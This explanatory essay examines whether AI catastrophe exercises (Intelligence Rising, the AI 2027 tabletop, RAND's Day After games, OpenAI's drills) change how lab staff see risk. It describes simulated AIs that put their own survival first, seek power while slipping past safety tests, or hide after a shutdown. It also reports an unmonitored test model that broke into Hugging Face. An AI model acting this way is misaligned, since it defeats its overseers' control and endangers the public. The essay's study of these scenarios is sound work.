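# Participatory futures exercises and how AI lab staff see catastrophic risk

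## What are participatory futures exercises, and what are they meant to change in AI lab staff?

A participatory futures exercise is a structured session in which people build or act out possible futures and then reflect together on what happened. Armed forces, emergency planners, oil companies and city governments have run such sessions for decades. More recently, researchers have run them on artificial intelligence. Some of these deal with catastrophic outcomes, meaning mass harm or a lasting loss of human control, caused by AI systems or by people misusing them. Some organisers hope participants will take the danger more seriously and act differently afterwards. Such a change would matter most among the staff of AI labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable models. No controlled study seems to have tested whether the exercises have this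 effect on lab staff.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, described one session in a June 2025 post, *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. There were a dozen participants. Two played the US president and the president's chief of staff, one played the whole AI safety community, and Adler played the AI. Events moved at the pace of AI 2027, a forecast in which AI systems speed up their own development, and each half-hour round stood for a few months. Adler began by rolling dice to set the AI's values, and the result was an AI that would choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it had to pick one. Other games also include company roles. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a game with eight players, in which two play chief executives of technology companies and two play the heads of those companies' AI labs.

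Adler's title suggests that the afternoon changed his mind about something, but he is an awkward test case. That January, Fortune (2025) had reported that he had quit OpenAI and thought the labs were taking a risky gamble with humanity. So he was probably worried before the exercise, and he no longer had a lab job where he could act differently afterwards.

### The family of methods

Participatory futures exercises include several methods, and people use the names loosely. The most useful way to tell the methods apart is by what participants do and what they have at the end.

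| Method | What participants do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario planning | Research trends, write a few contrasting stories about the future, try plans against them | Written scenarios and, with luck, a revised strategy |
| Future workshop | Criticise the present, imagine a better future freely, then work out first steps | Shared proposals |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through a simulated emergency in assigned roles as it unfolds | Gaps in plans, recommendations, sometimes changed views |
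| Role-play game | Pursue a character's goals over several turns, with or against other players | A run of decisions and consequences to discuss |
| Drill | Carry out the organisation's own emergency procedure | Practised staff, and a check on whether the procedure works |
| Premortem | Imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why | A list of weaknesses while there is still time to fix them |

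*Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), gives the standard account of the tabletop exercise. In a basic tabletop, the facilitator presents an emergency, and the situation stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems. In a more advanced one, the facilitator keeps adding information, perhaps through a written message or a simulated phone call (practitioners call this an inject), and the group's decisions carry forward. Most of the purposes FEMA lists for a tabletop involve checking plans, but they also include "achieving changes in perceptions." The idea that an exercise should change what people think is therefore older than the use of these exercises on AI.

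In a tabletop, a participant's assigned role may be their own job, while a role-play game usually requires players to adopt someone else's goals. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) similarly distinguishes scenario planning, where participants explore possible futures as one team, from wargaming, where they play against each other. Real sessions mix the types, as Adler's did by combining a tabletop with a role-play game.

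Drills differ from futures exercises because they start from an existing procedure. Lab engineers can become good at cutting off access to a stolen model, for example, without forming any view on whether AI might end in catastrophe. Some exercises do explore the unknown but have purposes unrelated to staff beliefs. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, reports that labs are gaming out a political backlash against their products, which sounds like preparing the company's response. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, describe a workshop whose contributors included OpenAI and Anthropic staff. It proposed tabletop exercises as one way to build trust and avoid international crises.

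Avin and colleagues designed their game both to explore possible futures and to train AI developers and policy professionals to reflect on and prepare for the problems ahead. Much of the training happens in the debrief, a guided discussion after play ends. The facilitator reveals whatever was hidden during the game. Players then judge how well their characters did, say what surprised them, and record where they think the facilitator portrayed the world inaccurately. Avin and colleagues expect this to help players retain the lessons. Their early evidence for that is thin, consisting of most players saying they would play again and many wanting to read more.

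### Where the methods came from

In the late 1940s, Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. The screenwriter Leo Rosten suggested calling them "scenarios", according to Art Kleiner's *The man who saw the future* in strategy+business. Kahn thought people could plan better for the future even though they couldn't predict it, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*. RAND still uses scenarios, including in its "Day After AGI" series, in which participants play senior US security officials facing a crisis set off by advanced AI.

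The oil company Royal Dutch Shell turned scenarios into a management tool. Wilkinson and Kupers, who both worked at Shell, write in *Living in the Futures* (2013) that in 1965 the company told a veteran employee, Ted Newland, to think about the future. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* explains that from 1967 the planners drew on the Hudson Institute, which Kahn had founded after RAND. Newland and his colleague Pierre Wack asked only that a story be plausible. They dropped Kahn's interest in probabilities and avoided a French school's focus on what *should* happen. By early 1973 they were warning managers that oil, then about $2 a barrel, could reach $10. It reached $13 by 1975. Kleiner credits the scenarios with helping Shell come through the crisis better than its rivals, partly because its managers had already started cutting waste.

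*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), Jenny Andersson's study of Shell's scenarios, argues that the company also used them strategically, to answer claims from oil-producing countries and environmental thinkers that oil was limited. A company that runs its own futures work gets to choose which futures people discuss, which is also a concern when an AI lab runs its own exercises.

In the 1960s and 1970s, the Austrian writer Robert Jungk developed future workshops for ordinary citizens, who in his view had to live in futures that experts and officials had planned for them. The term "participatory futures" belongs to this tradition. Ramos, Sweeney and colleagues (2019) use it in *Our futures*, a guide for the British innovation foundation Nesta, to mean ways of involving citizens in exploring or shaping possible futures. They want to spread long-term thinking beyond an elite, help people imagine futures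 they would like, and turn those images into action now. The UK government's foresight team also used the term in GO-Science's *Participatory Futures* (2021).

Using participatory futures exercises with lab engineers somewhat reverses their original purpose. In their guide, Ramos and colleagues complain that experts in technology companies, among others, already dominate thinking about the future, and they wanted to redress that. The techniques carry over easily enough, but the democratic justification doesn't, because a group of AI researchers represents only itself. Ramos and colleagues also acknowledge that evidence for the exercises is limited and that organisers often fail to evaluate them.

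### How an exercise is supposed to work on people

The case for putting lab staff through an exercise depends on a chain of effects:

exercise → risk perception → safety attitude → intention → behaviour → effect on the organisation

Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is, and the feelings that go with it. A safety attitude is how much weight the person thinks safety should get against speed, cost and other goals. Intention is what they say they will do, and behaviour is what they then do. Each of these can influence the next, but any one of those links can fail while the others work.

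People can complete an exercise without changing their view of the risk. Kleiner ran a scenario project for an internet provider at the height of the dot-com boom. The group came up with three futures of easy success and a miserable one, "Gruel", in which investment dried up. He could not get them to take Gruel seriously, and the company did not survive. Engineers may be especially hard to persuade. Deanne Julius, Shell's chief economist in the mid-1990s, told Wilkinson and Kupers that engineers tend to dismiss people who can't quantify their claims as "interesting (at best) mystics". AI researchers may also reject an exercise's premise. Avin and colleagues concede that their game assumes fast progress, which puts some people off, and they point out this bias in every debrief.

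An exercise that frightens someone won't necessarily make them want their lab to slow down. They might decide that rivals are careless and that their own, more careful lab should build advanced AI first. Avin and colleagues saw something similar in almost all of the games with a fixed set of roles and rules, where players kept spending as much as they could on more advanced AI even after earlier advances had proved destabilising. The players were following their characters' incentives, so this is weak evidence about what they would do at work, but it is still a reason not to assume that alarmed staff will favour restraint.

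People can also hold the right belief and plan nothing. According to Kleiner, everybody in the oil industry knew before the 1973 crisis that change in the Arab world was about to upset the market, but nobody was prepared to act. A researcher who cares a great deal about safety may likewise plan nothing if every available step looks like someone else's job. Even when people sincerely plan to act, they often don't follow through, which psychologists call the intention–behaviour gap. Napier Collyns, who spent years on Shell's scenario team, complained to Kleiner that scenario work had been diluted into workshops of three or four days, after which people felt their thinking had expanded and went back to business as usual.

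An organisation can also ignore staff who act on their beliefs. Shell's senior managers largely disregarded their planners' scenarios in the 1980s. Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher at OpenAI, disagreed with the leadership over priorities "for quite some time" before he resigned, by his account quoted in Fortune. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half the staff who once worked on long-term risks had gone. If the most worried people act on their beliefs by leaving, the remaining staff may well be less cautious on average than before, which can push the company in the wrong direction.

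The losses compound across the five arrows. If, for illustration, each arrow held for half the people who reached it, then of 96 engineers who took part, 48 would come to see the risk differently, 24 would also change their attitude, and three would end up having some effect on the company. That could be enough if one of the three stopped a dangerous release. But an exercise could also have a large effect on a questionnaire completed right afterward and almost no effect on the lab.

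The chain isn't the only way an exercise can work. An engineer might learn during a tabletop exactly whom to call in an emergency, and so become readier to report one, without thinking a catastrophe any more likely than before. But an evaluator can't credit the exercise with a result without examining the steps in between. Ramos and colleagues come close to making this mistake with a workshop in Hawai'i, where participants walked through hotel rooms made up as different versions of 2060. They present a 2012 climate law as a result of the workshop. They may be right, but legislators might have passed the law anyway, and readers can't tell which from the guide's account.

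### Three outcomes in one engineer's week

An engineer who trains models at a lab might see a test result suggesting that the new model gives more help with a dangerous chemistry question than the last one did. Her team might then argue about whether to hold the release for a week to find out why. How long a delay she thinks is justified reflects her *safety attitude*. A survey can measure this attitude. The usual problem is that people who have just spent an afternoon averting a simulated disaster can guess what answers the organisers want. Researchers call the resulting shift in answers a demand effect.

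On Wednesday she notices that the safety summary for outside evaluators leaves out the test. If she tells her manager, she is speaking up. If the manager dismisses her concern and she goes to the company's formal reporting channel or to a regulator, she is whistleblowing. *Whistleblowing readiness* requires both a stated willingness to do that and knowledge of how to do it: which office takes reports, what protection she would have, and which documents she may lawfully show.

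On Friday she gets an offer to join a team that is automating AI research. She can take it, ask to change the work, turn it down, or leave the company. Her *project choice* is which of these she does, whereas her readiness depends partly on what she says.

There is no particular reason to expect these changes to happen together. The same exercise might lead her to join a safety team without making her more likely to report anything. It might also persuade her that she can best keep some influence over a dangerous project by joining it and staying quiet.

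### Why lab staff are a special audience

A facilitator working with AI lab staff can't count on knowing more about the scenario than most of the room, as the facilitator of a flood exercise usually can. Lab staff know the technology, some of it from unreleased work, and will notice if a scenario gets it wrong. Avin and colleagues found that their players often had little idea what the head of an AI lab cares about or can do, and that everyone got more out of the game when players brought background knowledge. Lab staff would bring that knowledge, but they would also have better grounds than other players for dismissing a weak scenario.

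Lab staff also have more to lose. Many hold shares in their employer, so a conclusion that development should slow down could cost them money. Their confidentiality agreements limit how frankly they can talk in a session with outsiders. Running the exercise in-house avoids that problem, but then colleagues and perhaps managers are listening.

Staff at different labs may also start with different views of the risk. Jacob Coxon thinks many people at OpenAI have not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic understands them, according to The Washington Times (2026). *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) identifies him as a former researcher at both companies. This is one person's impression, but if he is right, an exercise might have room to change risk perception at OpenAI and very little at Anthropic, where any remaining gains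 would have to come from later steps in the chain.

AI lab staff differ from other participants most in how close they are to the decisions. An engineer who leaves a futures workshop alarmed about AI can add a test, refuse a task or argue for holding back a model the next morning, while a citizen can write to a politician. Staff can also act as a group. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Congress in 2026, he called an employee petition on the pacing of AI "very important", according to a reporter's notes in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

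## What happens in an exercise about catastrophic AI outcomes?

Exercises on AI catastrophe differ most in when the story starts and whom the players represent. Intelligence Rising, the current name of the game that Avin and colleagues described in 2020, starts years before any disaster, with governments and companies racing to build advanced AI. The exercise based on AI 2027 starts months before AI overtakes people, and one player acts as the AI. In RAND's "Day After" exercises, the disaster has usually already begun, and the players advise a president.

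### Intelligence Rising

Shahar Avin had the idea for the game *Intelligence Rising* in 2017, when he joined a three-person role-play about AI while visiting Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The role-play "did not end well", according to the game's page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. By 2020 Avin and his collaborators had run more than 30 events, each for 3 to 70 people.

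The early games had almost no rules. Players chose their own roles, which ranged from presidents to weapons makers to advocacy groups, and could do anything they had time for. The facilitator then decided what happened as a result. Players had to pursue their character's goals realistically but not too cautiously. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought had a 10% chance of happening. This rule seems sensible to me only if players know roughly what is likely, and many of them didn't.

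The freedom made games hard to compare, so the designers built a more structured version. Its eight players form four teams: the US government, the Chinese government, Google's parent company Alphabet, and the Chinese technology company Tencent. Each player starts with a sheet about their character and another about their organisation.

A turn covers a year or two. The teams negotiate, then choose their actions, some public and some secret. They might regulate a product, poach a rival's researchers or steal its work. Each organisation also has a limited supply of "AI talent", which it can put into products or into research that opens up further technologies on a branching chart. The team rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project, so a project with more talent will probably succeed sooner. The facilitator then announces the new state of the world.

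In one such announcement, set in 2035, unemployment is 17.1%, but most people are content because of a universal basic income. Somebody has developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Sources' confidence that it is safe ranges from 25% to 75%. A player running a lab would have to decide what to do next without firmer evidence about its safety.

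Sessions now last about four hours and often cover ten to fourteen years of game time. The free-form version usually ran until somebody built what CSER calls radically transformative AI, which could change most important parts of life in a practically irreversible way. Later versions added ways to win. In one, a team wins by keeping its hard power, soft power, cyber power or budget three points above everyone else's for a full turn, or by safely developing a transformative technology. Although the second rule rewards caution, the first gives players a reason to race regardless of what they think about AI.

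The game's facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. They repeatedly saw players in charge of companies stress safety when talking to governments but often neglect it inside their own firms. This is probably the most useful pattern for lab staff, because an engineer playing a chief executive may notice herself doing it. She might promise the president a careful release, then put all her firm's talent into the next model during the secret part of the turn. The facilitator reveals the secret moves in the debrief, so everyone sees how they differed from her promise.

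The exercise is weaker evidence about real companies. Most players have never run an AI lab, so they may be acting out what they already suspect of people who do. The designers also made talent scarce to create competition, and some of the neglect may come from that rule.

Avin and colleagues also found more hopeful patterns in the early structured games. Cooperation on safety helped all players and was often necessary for a good outcome. Teams reached agreements more easily when they started talking early or saw a common threat, such as a dangerous technology close to completion. They sometimes overlooked earlier spying and sabotage once they needed each other.

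The players also had trouble with the pace. As AI capabilities multiplied, players had more projects to choose from, and some picked one at random or settled for the first that looked good enough. The designers accept that their rules partly caused this, but they suspect that real decision-makers would have the same problem if AI sped up AI research.

### The AI 2027 exercise

The exercise from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, covers a much shorter period in more detail. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised a version in 2026, called *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, that begins in January 2028. A leading US company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. AI progress then speeds up, and participants play through it month by month. The roles include the US government,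 China, the press, and the leading company's leadership and safety team.

The organisers had run the exercise more than 30 times when they described it on the AI 2027 website. They list researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among past participants, along with congressional staffers and journalists. The list doesn't show how many lab researchers took part or what they did afterwards.

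In Intelligence Rising the facilitator plays the AI, but in this exercise a player does, and Adler took that role. Dice determined his character's values. This reflects the organisers' belief, which Adler shares, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the values of the first powerful ones will be partly a matter of luck. In each round his character became more capable, including at training its own successors. The other players pursued their own characters' goals. The organisers had chosen them partly for their experience in fields such as AI and national security.

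The dice roll settles one of the most disputed questions in the field before play begins. An alignment researcher, who tries to give AI systems the right goals, might object that her work should change the odds. A defender of the dice could reply that people in the real world won't know the result either, and that the exercise is about how players cope with not knowing.

A human also has to play an AI that is much smarter than any human. Adler admitted that his plans were "probably all worse" than a real superintelligence's would be, which may make the AI too easy to beat. But a facilitator might also let the AI succeed too easily, since nobody can show that a superintelligent plan would have failed. In another session, AIs gained a lot of power by advising everyone important, and one player wondered afterwards whether real systems would be that persuasive.

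The same session produced some problems that lab engineers would recognise. The AI wanted power but kept to certain ethical limits. The American labs' safety tests missed this because they mostly looked for flagrant misbehaviour that this AI would never have attempted. Later, during a power struggle inside one lab, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions an AI receives before a user types anything. An engineer could check at work the next day what their own lab's tests would miss and who there can change the system prompt.

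Sometimes the players decide how an exercise ends. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an AI wargame in which the AI openly turned on its makers and governments shut it down worldwide. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players talked it over and largely agreed that it would find a way back to power, so they counted the game as a loss. A sceptical engineer could reasonably ask how capable an AI can be on a few computers, since the ending depends on it and the players had only their own judgement to go on.

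### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND's format predates the current worry about AI. *Strategic Information Warfare* explains that RAND researchers used "The Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation before applying them to attacks on information systems. For AGI, RAND cut the format to two hours, with no preparation, so that it could repeat the exercise with many different groups. In October 2025, Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations and lists industry leaders among the people they are meant to prepare.

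*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025) gives the fullest account of a scenario, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran four times from spring 2025. Ten to sixteen people play the senior officials of the US National Security Council. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. Players represent their department's interests but don't have to imitate the real officeholders.

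In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a huge cyberattack. It has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. The players can question the expert, and their fictional staffs have prepared some options, but nobody can tell them who did it.

Every group got stuck on that question, because the answers called for incompatible responses:

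- If China did it, players considered it an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move elsewhere, for example against Taiwan.
- If terrorists did it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If an AI was acting on its own, they needed China's help quickly, to lock down networks before it spread.

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Players therefore looked for steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also worried about further attacks, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action.

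In the second turn, a week has passed and investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through the world's digital systems and taking over factories, and they don't communicate. All four groups now said that working with China was vital, and that a private channel for this kind of emergency should be set up in advance. All four also wanted to strike back at the AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to organise any of this.

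At the end, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first-turn decisions given what they now know. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it. Notetakers record the discussion throughout, and RAND's analysts turn the notes into lists of capabilities the government should have and plans it should write.

Smith and colleagues' breakdown of the players adds up to 50 people, with 17 current or former government officials, 33 analysts at RAND or elsewhere, and no category for AI company staff. Players discussed the labs mainly as organisations whose help the government would need, noting that most people who understand advanced AI work in the private sector.

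Other scenarios use the same format for different dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario in which China announces a crash programme to build AGI and an American company says it already has AGI. Players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they took "AGI" to mean.

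The European exercises are the most informative about the labs' role in a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers had no trustworthy way to assess the model and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. The second turn introduced an equally capable rival model with few safeguards, whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone could download. Whatever influence the ministers had over FlowGPT's developer did not help them deal with the rival model.

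### What a lab engineer would learn from each

The three designs leave different amounts to the players.

| | Intelligence Rising | AI 2027 exercise | RAND "Day After" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time covered | Often 10–14 years | Months per round in Adler's session | One week in Robot Insurgency |
| Who controls the AI | Facilitator and rules | A player | The written scenario |
| What chance decides | Whether research succeeds | The AI's starting values | Nothing in the published format |
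| Who sets the ending | Players, dice and facilitator | Players, including the AI, with a facilitator | RAND sets the crisis; players choose a response |

Intelligence Rising would teach an engineer most about the pressures on the people who run her company. During the game, she would have to weigh keeping a safety promise against a rival's progress, and would feel why a chief executive might break it. She would learn less about how an AI system goes wrong, because the game uses a few dice to represent most of the research.

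The AI 2027 exercise is closer to her work. If she plays the safety team, she may have to tell the company's leadership that a model isn't safe while they are trying to stay ahead of China. Of these designs, this one comes closest to letting her practise the kind of speaking up that a lab might need from her. If she plays the AI, she gets to look for weaknesses in the safety measures, as security engineers already do in their jobs.

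An AI lab employee would mostly learn from a RAND exercise what governments need from her lab. She might realise that, in a crisis, ministers could be relying on a risk assessment she helped to write. But she would be playing a minister or a security official, and the story starts after the decisions she could have influenced at work have been made. The backward-looking discussion at the end would probably be the most useful part for her, but only some groups have it.

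### How much the designers' assumptions decide

A game's rules, scenario and facilitator limit what can happen in it, as two variants of the AI 2027 exercise show. In one, the US leadership was far more worried and more competent than the organisers expect it to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was worried and competent, while the Americans behaved roughly as the players expected them to. The United States was ahead and didn't want to stop, China had little to offer it, and the AIs won easily.

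One session of each variant doesn't prove much, and one of the organisers thought China could have bargained harder. Still, a participant might have gone home optimistic after playing only the first variant, or frightened after playing only the second, without learning anything new about how likely the American government is to be cautious.

RAND's designers likewise chose loss of control for the Robot Insurgency scenario because of its potential scale, though they said it was unclear how it might happen. The scenario assumed the danger was real, so the players could not have found otherwise.

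The designers know about this problem and have several answers. Avin and colleagues say they assume fast progress partly because role-play works best on large, uncertain changes and partly because it makes a better game. Their more serious reason is that decision-makers will badly need the preparation if AI does transform the world within decades. They also try to limit the facilitator's influence by keeping up with current research. Girven describes RAND's aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Like a fire drill, an exercise with that aim can be useful even if the event it rehearses is unlikely.

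That answer works well when the purpose is to find gaps in a plan, but less well when it is to change how likely people think a catastrophe is. One of CSER's stated aims for Intelligence Rising, for example, is to make transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible". A participant who feels that way after four hours may have noticed a real possibility for the first time, or may just be reacting to having spent that time in a story where it happened.

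Avin and colleagues also cite evidence that role-play can predict decisions in conflicts. In research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, people who made forecasts by imagining themselves in the other side's position did very badly, even when they were experts. Groups who acted out the roles together predicted the real parties' decisions much more accurately. This supports the idea that interaction reveals things one person thinking alone would miss. But those researchers could check the role-plays against real decisions, which nobody can yet do for a conflict with a superintelligence. In other experiments, people who took on a role also interpreted the same briefing in a way that favoured their own side.

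Running the same scenario with one assumption changed would help more. Smith and colleagues plan to do this with Robot Insurgency, for example by letting future players trace the attack quickly. If those groups still can't agree on a response, tracing the attack wasn't the only obstacle. A lab could similarly give one group of engineers a safety test that catches the AI's hidden goals and another group a test that misses them. The engineers could then see how much the ending depended on the test and how much on what the company did with the result.

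## Which AI companies run such exercises, and for what purpose?

No AI company seems to have published an account of using a catastrophe exercise to change what its own researchers think. In the known exercises, participants mostly rehearse a response to an emergency or prepare for its political consequences, and they are usually executives or security specialists. Ordinary researchers mainly take part in games that outsiders run, such as the AI 2027 exercise.

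| Exercise | Main purpose | Reported participants |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety drills (promised in 2023) | Rehearsing a response | None named |
| OpenAI's preparedness exercises (2026) | Preparing for a range of scenarios | "Teams" |
| Planning at Anthropic, OpenAI and others (2026) | Preparing for political fallout | Top executives |
| Tabletop run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency (2024) | Sharing information about attacks | More than 50 government and industry experts |
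| US Army tabletop (2026) | Getting AI into cyber defence faster | 14 senior cybersecurity executives |

OpenAI has published two versions of its main safety framework and a list of the changes between them, so readers can trace what happened to its promises. These documents don't cover Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which have their own frameworks (the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Safety Framework). Any of these companies may also run exercises that it has never mentioned publicly.

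### OpenAI's safety drills

OpenAI's first plan for tracking and limiting catastrophic risks was its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). In it, the company told a new Safety Advisory Group to call for "safety drills", preferably at least once a year. The Preparedness team, which did the technical work on those risks, would manage the drills.

OpenAI wanted the drills to build "muscle memory" by having people practise responses to emergencies it could foresee. It also wanted to test those responses against "the pressures of our business or our culture". Suppose evaluators find, two days before a launch, that the new model is seriously useful for cyberattacks, and a rival has released something similar that morning. An ordinary drill would check that the evaluators know whom to call, but one that included the commercial pressure would also make the chief executive decide, in front of colleagues,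 whether to delay the launch. That would be much closer to a tabletop exercise, and it could plausibly affect how much weight participants give to safety.

The two example scenarios at the end of the same document leave out the pressure. In one, the Preparedness team forecasts that a model will reach the "critical" risk level for cybersecurity within six months. The advisory group accepts the evidence, the chief executive agrees to stop training until there are safeguards, and the board doesn't overrule him. Everyone agrees in the other scenario too. OpenAI only meant the scenarios to illustrate its procedure, but a drill based on them would give staff practice only with easy decisions.

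OpenAI also left decisions about drills to its leadership, who would be among the people tested. The chair of the advisory group would first make a recommendation, and the board could overrule the leadership's decision.

After 16 months, OpenAI dropped its promise to run safety drills for sudden emergencies. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "Deprioritize safety drills" as the tenth of twelve changes. The company said it was moving to "a more durable approach", continuous red-teaming, in which testers keep attacking its safeguards to see whether they hold. It kept a fast-track procedure for risks that develop suddenly.

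There is a reasonable case for this change. A drill tests how one group of people handles one scenario on one day, while the models and their safeguards keep changing. Red-teaming can also cover some human reactions. OpenAI's list of possible tests includes studies of whether people with the right expertise understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before serious harm occurs. But red-teaming mostly tests whether a safeguard works, and it can't show whether a company's chief executive would delay a profitable launch when one fails.

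Even a promise in a framework may offer little assurance. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues this about the whole document. The 2023 wording only recommended a yearly drill, and OpenAI didn't report in either version whether it had held one.

### After the Hugging Face breach

In August 2026, something close to the 2023 cybersecurity scenario happened. OpenAI paused work on its Astra model after finding that it might have reached the critical threshold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's new monitoring system wasn't running on that model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company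 had underestimated what the model could do.

It's unclear whether OpenAI should have kept the drills. A facilitator could have asked who would get the alert if an unreleased model escaped during a test, and somebody might have noticed that no monitor was watching for it. But a good red team could have found the same gap, and a drill designed by people who underestimated the model might have missed it.

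The breach strengthens the case for rehearsing now. Constantin reports that the new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, using roughly 20% extra computing. Someone then has to decide, possibly in the middle of the night, whether the alert justifies stopping an expensive training run. People can practise that decision in advance, including cases where stopping turns out to have been unnecessary.

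OpenAI had not publicly restored its commitment to drills before the breach. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes an incident response plan but does not commit the company to rehearsing it. Under the plan, staff judge how serious an incident is, notify the right teams, contain it and look for the root cause. They may also hold a retrospective, which resembles an exercise's debrief but follows a real incident.

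When OpenAI (2026) published that document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. It was still using the framework's thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical level. By then OpenAI had said it was rewriting the framework, and the new version could include drills again.

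It is less clear who would run the drills. In 2023, managing them was the job of OpenAI's Preparedness team. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

OpenAI still runs exercises of some kind. In October 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". These sound like tabletop exercises. The teams could include ordinary researchers, but the spokesperson didn't identify them, describe a scenario, or mention any comparison of participants' views before and after.

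### Planning for a public revolt

The spokesperson was responding to Curi's story *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026). Curi reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately "gaming out" how the public and politicians would turn on them after a catastrophe involving AI. Anthropic declined to comment.

The executives think the catastrophe would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. It could start with a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's internal tests, or with someone finding a harmful use for a model that is already available.

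Most of the planning concerns Congress. The planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move fast to shut AI down but would struggle to do so. Many members of Congress don't understand the technology, the economy now depends heavily on building AI infrastructure, and people can already download many capable models freely. The companies are therefore hurrying to educate members. According to Curi, executives know that regulation can't pass now but want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

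None of this necessarily involves an exercise. Wilkins, in his account of the same story, writes that the labs conduct "Pentagon-style war games", which suggests opposing teams and a facilitator. But Curi mentions the Pentagon's war games only to show that scenario planning is common elsewhere, and the work she describes could equally be a series of meetings and memos.

These executives are poor evidence on whether exercises change beliefs, because they seem to have been worried already, which leaves little room for an exercise to alarm them further. Curi writes that many top AI researchers and executives think a major incident is inevitable, and that many industry insiders told her they expected one within six to 12 months.

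Their planning is more informative about the later steps, from belief to action. If Curi is right, some of the people with the most power over AI development expect a disaster soon, and one of their responses is to prepare for the political consequences, such as hearings. They may also be doing a great deal to prevent it, which her article doesn't cover. But executives can apparently expect a catastrophe and still think it sensible to carry on developing AI.

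### Exercises with governments

In June 2024 CISA brought AI companies together to simulate a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* describes it as the first joint exercise of this kind. More than 50 AI experts from the US government, foreign governments and industry took part in the four-hour simulation at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir sent people.

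CISA didn't publish the scenario, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a catastrophe or a more ordinary hack. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, said it dealt with "threats we are seeing now" and with how government and companies could share information about them. The most concrete benefit he described was that CISA learned whom to contact at the companies when something goes wrong, and the companies learned whom to contact in government. The agency also planned to use the lessons in a playbook for AI security incidents.

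A list of contacts is a good result for an exercise like this, but Axios doesn't report any attempt to measure whether the exercise made anyone more ready to report an incident or changed how the participants from OpenAI saw the risk.

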